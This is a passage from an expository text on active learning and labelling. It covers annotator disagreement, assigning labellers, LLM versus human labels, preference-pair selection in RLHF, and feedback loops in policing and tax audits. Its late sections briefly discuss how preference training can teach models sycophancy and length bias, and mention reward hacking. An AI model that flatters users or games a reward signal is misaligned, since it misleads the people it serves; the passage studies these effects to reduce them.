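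One alternative, called a soft label, is to keep the share of votes, here 40%, and train the model to predict it. This preserves the disagreement but not who disagreed, and it still depends on who is on the panel. Averages can also mislead. Suppose that on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very toxic), four people answer 1, one answers 2, two answer 4 and three answer 5. The average is 2.9, although nobody answered 3.

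*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) detects such splits by taking the largest rise in votes as one moves away from the most popular answer and dividing it by that answer's votes. The score is zero when the votes have a single peak. In the example, votes rise from zero at 3 to two at 4, and the most popular answer has four votes, so the score is 0.5.

The researchers then tested whether known groups could explain the splits in four data sets on toxic or unsafe language, and found that gender and race consistently explained part of them. In the two data sets with only five or six labels per comment, some comments stayed split however the labellers were grouped. A likely reason is that these comments had too few labels to show the pattern. The researchers estimate that 20 labellers per comment are usually enough, several times what most projects pay for.

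Other methods save money by avoiding dissenting labels. *Minority Reports* (2025) predicts which planned labels will disagree with the eventual majority and cancels those assignments. This makes sense when most dissent comes from tired workers or unclear pictures, as in the image task it studied. In the example above, the method would stop asking the three people the post is about.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) keeps minority views without needing to know the labellers' backgrounds. It groups labellers into a few clusters based on how often each pair agrees, then trains a model with a separate output for each cluster. Across 40 data sets in 18 languages, this predicted labels better than training on the majority vote or modelling each person separately. But the researchers scored the final predictions against majority labels, so the result suggests that minority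 views help a model predict the majority, not that the model represents the minority well.

A fair vote can also mean that different groups receive positive labels at nearly equal rates. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* introduces FairCrowd, which adjusts the combined labels until they meet this standard. This protects the people being judged but does nothing for labellers who were outvoted.

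### Choosing a person for each example

Asking 20 people about every post is expensive, so it would help to know whom to ask about which post. van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, added this choice to the usual loop:

1. They collect a first batch of labels at random, with one person labelling each text.
2. They train a small language model to predict what share of people would give each label.
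3. A query rule picks the next texts, either at random or by entropy.
4. A second rule picks one person to label each text.
5. They add the new labels, train the model again and return to step 3.

They tried four rules for step 4. The simplest picks a person at random. "Label minority" finds the label that is rarest so far and picks whoever has given it most often. "Semantic diversity" picks the person whose earlier texts are least like the new one. "Representation diversity" compares everyone's record of texts and labels and picks the person whose record is least like the others. None of the rules uses race, age or any other personal detail.

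The tests used three data sets that include many people's individual labels. In the first, people judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In the second, they identified the moral values in tweets, and in the third, they rated how hateful social media comments were. The researchers calculated an F1 score for each labeller, using that person's own labels as the correct answers. The scores below are averages for the 10% of labellers whose labels the model predicted worst.

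| | Chatbot safety | Tweets about care | Dehumanising comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the collection | 990 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Labellers | 172 | 23 | 8,000 |
| Average labels per text | 73 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst-served tenth: trained on every label | 12.3 | 37.7 | 0 |
| Worst-served tenth: active learning, everyone labels each chosen text | 13.3 | 39.2 | 0 |
| Worst-served tenth: one random person per text | 16.7 | 37.7 | 0 |
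| Worst-served tenth: best rule for choosing the person | 18.4 | 42.3 | 0 |

On chatbot safety, the best rule used 38% fewer labels than training on everything and worked better for these labellers. Most of the improvement came from collecting labels one at a time, which raised the score from 12.3 to 16.7 even when people were picked at random, and saved almost as many labels. Choosing people deliberately added another 1.7 points, but that gain could be noise because the results are averages of only three runs.

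Representation diversity made a clearer difference on another measure, the distance between the model's predicted shares and the label each person gave. For the worst-served labellers, this distance fell from 0.453 with random people to 0.370. The distance from the crowd as a whole rose from 0.100 to 0.142. The rule had exaggerated disagreement. By the end, its labels showed the right amount of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% with random selection. A model trained on exaggerated disagreement will predict something close to an even split, which is never very far from anyone's view. Some of the gain for minorities may therefore come from these near-even predictions.

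The method needs a large pool of labellers. It works as intended when the rule can select from 73 people for each conversation, but with only three or four it soon runs out of people to choose from, and on the dehumanising comments every method scored zero. Part of this problem comes from the simulation, which could only use people who had already labelled a given text. A live project could ask anyone it employs, but it would have to keep a varied group of people available throughout.

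Another weakness of "Label minority", which the simulation can't reveal, is that someone who often gives the rare label might just be careless rather than a member of the group under attack. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledge that seeking every label equally can make the data too sensitive to noise.

### Sending hard cases to the most accurate people

Other tasks do have a right answer, and there the aim is to find whoever is most likely to know it. OLAS, the method by Ahadi and colleagues described earlier, does this by estimating how likely each person is to mislabel each example. In its simplest version, the expected error is

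$$\epsilon(a,e)=e\,(1-a),$$

where $e$ is the example's entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a$ is the labeller's accuracy.

Suppose four warranty claims have entropies of 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. One technician is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and each has time for two claims. Expected error is a claim's entropy times the technician's error rate. If the better technician takes the two hardest claims, the highest expected error is $0.4\times0.4=16\%$. If the less accurate one takes them, it is $1.0\times0.4=40\%$. Ahadi and colleagues prove that matching the hardest examples to the most accurate people always minimizes the highest expected error. The proof holds for any formula in which expected error rises with entropy and falls with accuracy. OLAS also skips any example whose expected error would exceed a set limit.

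OLAS achieved its most impressive results in simulations that favoured it. The simulation made a label wrong whenever the expected error reached 0.2, and OLAS rejected any assignment with an expected error above 0.2, so the setup ensured that it avoided practically every wrong label. A test on music clips is more informative. It used genre labels that 44 crowd workers had given to 700 clips, with an average accuracy of 73%. These are the models' final F1 scores.

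| | Random worker | Most accurate workers take the hardest clips |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 0.650 | 0.677 |
| Clips chosen by entropy | 0.671 | 0.690 |

Choosing the worker helped about as much as choosing the clip, and doing both helped most. The full OLAS method scored 0.682, so skipping risky clips brought no further benefit. Majority voting did worst, at 0.577, because it uses several labels on each clip and so covers far fewer clips. But only 9.6% of the possible worker-clip pairs had a real label, and the researchers simulated the rest from each worker's estimated accuracy.

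This kind of assignment can be unfair to the labellers. People with low accuracy estimates receive only easy cases, so they can't show that they can handle hard ones. If difficult work brings better pay or a better reputation, a low early estimate can hold someone back for a long time. Such estimates are often rough. The music study had about 13 clips with known answers per worker, so the estimate for someone who is right 73% of the time has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Two equally good workers could easily be assigned very different cases.

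Ahadi and colleagues suggest updating the estimates as work comes in, monitoring who receives which cases, and reserving a small share of the budget for cases outside each person's usual range. They did not test these safeguards. The problem is worse on subjective tasks, where developers often measure accuracy by agreement with the majority. The three members of the religious group in the voting example would count as inaccurate by that measure, and the rule would stop sending them the contested posts.

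### People, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on the same comments

If a language model can label everything for a few dollars, there may be little reason to choose carefully which examples to label or who labels them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* tested this idea on comments under the TikTok videos of six German political parties. The task was to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy.

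The researchers collected 277,902 comments and used a language model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of these. At least three workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments kept for tuning and testing, and one worker labelled each of the 3,800 used for training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, which anyone can download, labelled all 25,974.

People and models answered the same two questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes.

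The researchers compared seven conditions, three with human labels and four with model labels, and used the labels to train four small German or multilingual classifiers. The table shows the average F1 score across these classifiers, with equal weight given to hostile and other comments. Each classifier's score is an average of ten runs.

| Training labels | People | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 | Cost: people | Cost: GPT-5.2 |
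|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530, chosen by entropy | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 | $44 | $0.57 |
| 530, chosen at random | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.668 | $44 | $0.57 |
| 3,800 | 0.732 | 0.739 | 0.710 | $316 | $4.10 |
| 24,774 | – | 0.750 | 0.735 | – | $28 |

When GPT-5.2 and humans labelled the same 3,800 comments, their labels were about equally useful. GPT-5.2's advantage came from labelling the whole pool, which cost $28, compared with $316 for the human training labels. With the whole pool labelled by GPT-5.2, three of the four classifiers did 2 to 5 points better than with human labels, and the fourth did 2 points worse. Qwen3.5's labels were as useful as the crowd workers' only when it labelled the whole pool.

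None of the four active learning rules tested (entropy, BALD, core-set and BADGE) consistently beat random sampling by a useful margin. Entropy was the best rule in 11 of 12 combinations of classifier and labeller, but its lead over random sampling, averaged over the whole run, was only about 1 point. Switching the labeller from Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.2 added about 3 points with 3,800 labels.

The wording of the question also mattered. When GPT-5.2 was asked a single question about hostility, it flagged 30% of the pool. With the two questions it flagged 22%, about the same share as crowd workers flagged in the test data. On comments about welfare and jobs, the share fell from 62% to 34%. The single question seems to have encouraged the model to treat any negative comment that mentioned immigrants as hostile. People had also struggled with the single question, and in a pilot they agreed with each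 other only slightly more often than chance would predict.

Splitting the question did not help with comments about border control. GPT-5.2 labelled them hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and Qwen3.5 55 points more often. The researchers suspect that both models react to border vocabulary combined with a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. Too few comments were about border control to affect the overall scores much. But a platform using such a classifier would repeatedly flag people who were criticising a policy, and labelling more comments with the same model would repeat the error.

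Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of the errors were made with over 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Many platforms send only uncertain cases to human moderators, so the moderators would see fewer of these errors. Uncertainty sampling would also miss these errors, for the same reason it missed the market traders.

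The filtered pool limits what the study shows about active learning. About one comment in five was hostile, so random sampling found plenty of examples and a query rule could add little. Searching for something that occurs once in 10,000 comments would be a very different test. Filtering could also have removed relevant comments. The researchers checked 500 of the discarded ones and found no mention of immigration, but they used GPT-5.2 for the check.

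The second is the panel of six, all of whom lived in Germany. Most were white, and the researchers had not screened them for their political views. When the study finds that a model "over-flags" border control, it means that the model flags it more than these six people did. An outside expert who relabelled 120 of the test comments agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them. This is reassuring about the quality of the crowd's labels, but it doesn't show how people missing from the panel would have labelled the comments.

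The human training labels were also at a disadvantage because each came from one person, while the test used majority votes, and the workers often disagreed. The same $316 would have bought three votes on each of about 1,270 comments. The study did not try this, so it may underestimate what careful human labelling can achieve.

### Model labels or human ones

Besides costing less than human labels, model labels spare people from reading thousands of hateful comments, which can harm them psychologically. They also make it cheap to relabel the data from scratch when the guidelines change.

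*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues against using language models to label data. It argues that the field already treats disagreement as noise, and that model labels make this worse by replacing many points of view with one. People are left to check the model's answers, which exposes them to the anchoring described earlier.

This argument is strong for hate speech but much weaker for warranty claims, where varied opinions about which part was faulty are no advantage. It also applies to a lot of human labelling, since a majority vote among six similar people doesn't reflect many points of view either. However, a developer can recruit different people, and it is much harder to make a model answer as they would.

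In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive different age groups found a set of Reddit comments. The confidence intervals around its estimates contained the group's real average 12% of the time. This rose to 13% when they told the model to answer as a member of the group, and to 53% when they showed it a few human ratings. It reached 95% when they used a modest number of human ratings to correct the model's estimates statistically.

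They also tried directing the human ratings towards the groups the model predicted worst, which turned out to be people over 50. Weights like those described earlier corrected for the uneven sampling. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| | Offensiveness: over 50 | Offensiveness: all age groups | Politeness: over 50 | Politeness: all age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings spread evenly | 5.6 | 3.9 | 13.6 | 6.4 |
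| Human ratings directed at the worst-predicted groups | 5.2 | 6.0 | 11.2 | 7.1 |

Directing the ratings helped the over-50s, especially on politeness, but it made the estimates less accurate on average. On offensiveness, the harm to the other groups was much larger than the benefit to the over-50s. The correction itself had a far larger effect than the choice of where to direct the human ratings.

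A sensible plan for a task like the TikTok one would be to let a model label most of the training data and spend the human budget on labeling the test set. The human annotators should include people the posts are about, and the developer should keep each annotator's answer as well as the majority's. If only the majority's answer is kept, a model that agrees with six annotators out of ten looks correct, even if the other four include every annotator the post attacks.

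## Choosing which answers people compare when training language models

A chatbot's answer to an open question rarely has one correct label, so developers often ask people which of two answers is better. A query rule can choose both the questions and the two answers people see. The pool of answers has no fixed size because a language model can always write more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, adds a third decision, which labeller to ask.

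### From choices to rewards

A reward model gives each answer a number, and developers fit those numbers to people's choices. They usually do this with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, it sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

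where $r$ is the reward. Suppose someone asks how to remove a wine stain, and the model gives one answer a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. The predicted chance that a person picks the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the person does pick it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, about 0.31. If they pick the other, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two rewards towards each other more forcefully. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction.

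The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Under the usual penalty, with weight $\beta$, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs this relationship backwards. It needs no separate reward model, because it treats

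$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}$$

as the reward, where $p_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training. With $\beta=0.2$, an answer that has become ten times more likely has an implicit reward of about 0.46.

### Asking where reward models disagree

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. The researchers gathered ten times as many candidate pairs as people would see. Three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the earlier choices, predicted which clip people would prefer in each pair. People then saw the pairs on which the predictions varied most. Like BALD, this rule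 skips pairs for which every model gives both clips about even odds.

The researchers then replaced this rule with random pairs, using simulated choices that followed the true score (700 per robot task and 5,500 per game). In some tasks, the disagreement rule had led to worse performance than random pairs. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and would ideally have picked the comparisons with the highest expected value of information.

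The timing of the comparisons could also matter a great deal. When all of them came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Longer clips were also more useful per comparison. *LEMUR* (2026) similarly found that, in simulated control tasks, the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more than picking uncertain pairs, which gave a modest gain over random pairs.

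### Picking pairs the model is sure about

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) used an early query rule that is nearly the opposite of uncertainty sampling. While fine-tuning models with DPO, they requested labels for the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, $|\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)|$, to catch confident mistakes. DPO weights each comparison by the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler rejected. With a gap of 3, that weight is about 5% if the model was right and 95% if it was wrong, while a pair with no gap always gets 50%. The rule therefore depends on the model being confidently wrong fairly often, which is most likely early in fine-tuning.

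In each round, the researchers drew thousands of prompts, had the current model write two answers to each, and sent the 128 highest-scoring pairs to GPT-4, which supplied all the labels and also judged the results. The models had about 800 million parameters, and their tasks were to complete film reviews positively and to summarise Reddit posts.

With 256 comparisons, the review model beat the original model 82% of the time, compared with 76% when pairs were chosen at random. With 512 comparisons, the summary model beat human-written summaries 60% of the time, compared with 56% with random pairs. A variant that first picked prompts with high entropy reached 89% on reviews with 512 comparisons, about a third fewer than the 768 that random selection used to reach 88%. On summaries, the variant did not consistently beat the simpler rule.

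In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the entropy-and-gap rule on four newer models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per round. They suggest that newer models have already learned most of what they need in pretraining, and that their answers vary enough for a random pair to be informative.

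The active rule helped prevent collapses. With one of the smaller models, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, mostly because some runs collapsed. The active rule kept accuracy almost unchanged. But under either method, a high win rate with a judge could be misleading. With the weakest judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting point while losing over 10 points of general accuracy.

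### The largest reported savings

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters on fewer than 20,000 choices, and it did as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000. For each prompt, the current model writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small networks estimates the outcome of each pair, and the method selects the pair whose estimates vary most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the estimates varied least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most for "positive" and "Neutral."

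Choosing better pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its answers from the original model, whereas the new one kept updating the model and comparing its latest answers. Even with random pairs, continual updating did much better than the standard method. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending fitted curves well beyond the data.

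*ActiveUltraFeedback* compares query rules more cleanly because it varies only the rule. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 30 models and used each rule to pick two of them. An ensemble estimated each answer's reward, with an upper and a lower bound. Their DeltaUCB rule picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the upper bound of one answer minus the lower bound of the other. An older rule, InfoMax, picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

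Suppose answer A has an estimated reward between 1.5 and 2.5, answer B between 0.8 and 2.8, and answer C between −1.5 and −0.5. InfoMax picks A and B because the chance that A beats B could be from 21% to 85%. DeltaUCB picks B and C because B's reward could exceed C's by as much as 4.3.

The table shows percentage-point improvements over the starting model. The fine-tuning column averages four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference.

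| Rule | Pair it picks | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest optimistic gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | One probably good answer and one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's answer and a small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

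Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen with DeltaUCB or DRTS produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection in this setting, although *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) had found that it needed far fewer queries than other methods.

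Picking uncertain pairs worked well for Asghari and colleagues but badly for Melikidze and colleagues, probably because the two projects used the pairs differently. Melikidze and colleagues trained the language model directly on the selected pairs, so it learned little from pairs of similar answers. Asghari and colleagues used uncertain pairs to improve a reward model, then trained the language model partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

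DeltaQwen, the best rule for fine-tuning, uses no labels. It simply treats the answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. Its success suggests that the comparisons in this test mostly taught the model to prefer competent answers to incompetent ones. The same shortcut doesn't work for questions of taste or values.

None of these savings has been shown with people making the choices. Melikidze and colleagues had a language model judge the answers. Asghari and colleagues simulated choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback, and used the same model to score the results. The tests with real people are smaller and come from control tasks. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each answered 100 queries about a maze. Randomly chosen queries did slightly better than queries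 chosen by ensemble disagreement on individual users' data, and slightly worse when the researchers pooled all 600 answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that, on crowd workers' choices, no method did better with active queries than with random ones, though none predicted the choices well.

### Contested comparisons

People often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 10,000 pairs of answers that several people had compared and found conflicting choices on about 39%, after leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference.

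Whether a query rule selects such pairs depends on how it measures uncertainty. If 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, an entropy rule will keep selecting pairs like this one even after the reward models have learned that split, while an ensemble rule will stop, as would BALD. DeltaUCB tends not to select the pair even at the start, because the gap between the two answers is small.

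Avoiding hard pairs has a drawback, though. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that it is impossible to recover someone's preferences exactly without seeing choices close to the point where they would change their mind. Those are probably also the hardest choices to make.

RLHF can make a model almost always give the answer that a small majority prefers. If 60% of the panel prefers the blunt answer, its reward is higher than the gentle answer's by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If the original model gave the two answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the blunt answer about 98% of the time. If 60% had preferred the gentle answer, the model would give that one about 98% of the time. The choice of panel, which the previous section showed can change a label, can therefore change which answer almost every user sees.

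In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured how pair selection affects the worst-served group. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one noisy comparison per person. Their active rule picks one coffee that the current system would be likely to serve and another at random. They scored each group by dividing the satisfaction it could get from its best fixed mix of coffees by the satisfaction it got, so 1.10 means the best mix would give 10% more.

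When the system learned one mix for everyone from random pairs, the worst-served group's average score was 1.267. Letting the system serve groups differently, still with random pairs, lowered that score to 1.105. Choosing the pairs with the active rule lowered it only a little further, to 1.093, so knowing who was answering helped these groups far more than choosing which pairs to show them.

### When a judge's errors stop cancelling out

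Few studies directly measure how a query rule affects bias in preference data. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, examining language models that judge answers in place of people. A judge may look unbiased on average because its errors cancel out. Suppose it picks the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on coding questions and 10 points too rarely on medical ones. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero. If a query rule draws 80% of its comparisons from coding and the rest from medicine, the average error becomes $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$ points in favour of longer answers.

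In general, the error that reaches the reward model is

$$b_\xi=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\delta(z)X(z)],$$

where $\delta(z)$ is the judge's error on comparison $z$, $X(z)$ is the difference between the two answers' features (such as length), and $\xi$ is the mix of comparisons that the rule selects. Active learning changes $\xi$, so checking the judge on a random sample beforehand doesn't guarantee that its errors will still cancel out.

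The proposed rule, NAOD, estimates people's preferences and the judge's quirks together. It gives less credit to a comparison if the preferences and quirks would have nearly the same effect on the label. The researchers tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. They used 17 judges and combined a few hundred human votes with up to 1,024 of a judge's labels. In the table, regret measures how far the resulting model differs from one based on a large separate set of human votes.

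| Query rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| NAOD without the adjustment for judge bias | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing pairs by entropy did worse than collecting no new labels. This doesn't prove that judge bias was responsible, since entropy can do badly for other reasons. The rules in the last two rows provide better evidence because they differ only in whether they account for the judge's bias when choosing pairs. Accounting for it reduced regret by 29% but hardly changed how many votes the model predicted correctly. The method also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. In a simulation with little earlier data, accounting for the bias made the results worse.

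### Long answers and flattering ones

NAOD can adjust for a judge's quirks because it can compare the judge's choices with human votes. If people also favour long or flattering answers, this comparison can't detect the problem. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. Longer answers can contain more useful detail, so this is not always a fault. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, checking whether extra words alone can make a reward model favour a wrong answer to a mathematics question.

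If labellers share a preference for longer answers, collecting more comparisons will only measure that preference more precisely, as with other shared label errors. A query rule could keep this preference out of their choices by showing people only pairs of equal length, but those choices would then not show how long an answer should be.

Selection could also make the problem worse. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that reward models' most confident predictions, including their confident mistakes, mostly tracked answer length. A rule that picks pairs with large predicted gaps may therefore pick many that differ mainly in length. Labellers will correct the model's bias if they judge those pairs on substance, but reinforce it if they also prefer longer answers. Rules based on disagreement have a similar risk, and the test plan in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that they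 may favour longer answers.

The available check on length is indirect. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selected pairs that already had labels, and compared its rule with taking the longest 10%. The longest pairs produced a better reward model than random ones but a clearly worse one than the rule did, so the rule did more than pick long answers. This doesn't show whether the selection made the reward model favour length. The main results of Muldrew, Asghari, Melikidze and their colleagues don't show this either, since they are win rates and benchmark scores.

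*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that a pair of answers can shift the reward towards agreement only if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Removing such pairs would prevent people's choices from teaching a model to flatter, but would also prevent those choices from teaching it when to correct someone.

People's preference for agreeable answers varies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three data sets. HH-RLHF contains choices by crowd workers acting as the user, Chatbot Arena has votes from real users, and Community Alignment has choices by people in five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one.

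| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, because the user is often right. But a model trained mostly on such cases may learn that agreeing is good in general. The problem would then be the mix of examples, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed. A query rule could help by selecting more comparisons in which the user is wrong. On moral questions, this would probably work with labellers like those in Community Alignment, but with voters like those on Chatbot Arena, it would collect more votes for flattery.

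## Evidence from systems in use

Police forces, tax authorities and welfare offices often use a model to decide whom to examine, and they learn the truth only about the people they examine. Few would call this active learning. They want to find crime or unpaid tax, not improve the model, so they pick the cases with the highest predicted risk rather than the most uncertain ones. But where their findings go back into the training data, the loop is the same as in active learning and can go wrong in the same ways. Others use active learning explicitly, including lawyers who search large document collections and a Google team that screens advertisements.

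### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases that defendant beforehand. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to show why such records are a poor test of a model, because they contain outcomes only for people whom a judge chose to release.

Like the loan officers who rejected people after an interview, judges may act on something that isn't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 of them, of whom 6 fail to return, and jails the other 40 because of how they behave in court. If half of those 40 would have failed to return, the true rate for all 100 is 26%, but the rate in the records is 10%. A model that recommended releasing all 100 would look much safer than it is.

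Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid this problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and one judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while another releases 70. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 releases, whose outcomes are all known, and count the 20 that the model rates as riskiest as jailed. That leaves 70 releases to compare with the stricter judge's 70. The comparison works even if both judges rely on information they never recorded, but it gives no information about the ten people the lenient judge jailed.

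*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes selective labels as a central difficulty in testing AI systems for criminal justice, healthcare and finance. Police and tax inspectors are in a slightly better position than judges because they can investigate anyone, though this takes resources and they may stop looking in the right places.

### Two districts with the same crime

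Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied what happens when police patrol most where they have recorded the most crime. They model the records as an urn, with a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random and send their one officer to the matching district.
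2. The officer finds a crime there with some fixed probability. Suppose it is 50% in both districts.
3. The police put the ball back. If the officer found a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

If A starts with 6 records and B with 4, perhaps because police used to patrol A more, the officer has a 60% chance of going to A on the first day. On average, A gains 0.3 records that day and B gains 0.2. This is the same 60:40 ratio as in the old records, so the new records seem to confirm it. A's expected share of the records stays at 60% however long this continues.

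In any one city, A's share of patrols eventually settles at a random level. Ensign and colleagues use a known result that this level follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 6 and 4, A has about a 75% chance of permanently getting more than half the patrols, and about a 27% chance of getting more than 70%. A longer history makes the imbalance harder to shift. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's chance of keeping more than half the patrols is about 98%.

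Unequal crime rates skew patrols further. If officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to B, although B has only 52% of the crime.

The correction is to throw some of the records away. When the officer finds a crime, the police record it with a probability equal to the other district's share of the urn. At 60:40, they keep 40% of the crimes found in A and 60% of those found in B. On average, A gains $0.6\times0.5\times0.4=0.12$ records a day and B gains $0.4\times0.5\times0.6=0.12$. The new records are now balanced and gradually outnumber the old ones. After 40 of them, A's expected share is 26 out of 50, or 52%. (Importance weights would do the same job without discarding anything, provided that police keep visiting both districts.)

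The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past records. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the urn counted only crimes that officers found, the first area ended up with all the patrols. With the correction, its share settled near 56.7%. The same correction also worked on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system that police forces were using at the time, although the predictions remained noisy.

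Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports arrive regardless of where the police are. If reports and officers' own findings count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive puts the first area's share at about 60%. This is only 3 points too high, a much smaller error than sending every patrol to one place. The result assumes that people report crime equally reliably everywhere, which the researchers doubt.

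The correction also assumes that officers notice and record the same offences in both districts. Suppose crime is equal, but officers record something on 50% of visits to A and 25% of visits to B because they overlook minor offences in B. The corrected urn would then send two thirds of the patrols to A, because it adjusts for how often each district is visited but not for label bias. These results come from simulation, so they can show how a feedback loop would arise but not how much harm one has done in a real city.

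### Random tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) avoids part of this loop by auditing about 15,000 randomly selected tax returns each year. It samples within classes of taxpayers, and examiners check the returns almost line by line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that one of the agency's scoring systems learns only from these audits. The people it selects therefore never enter its training data.

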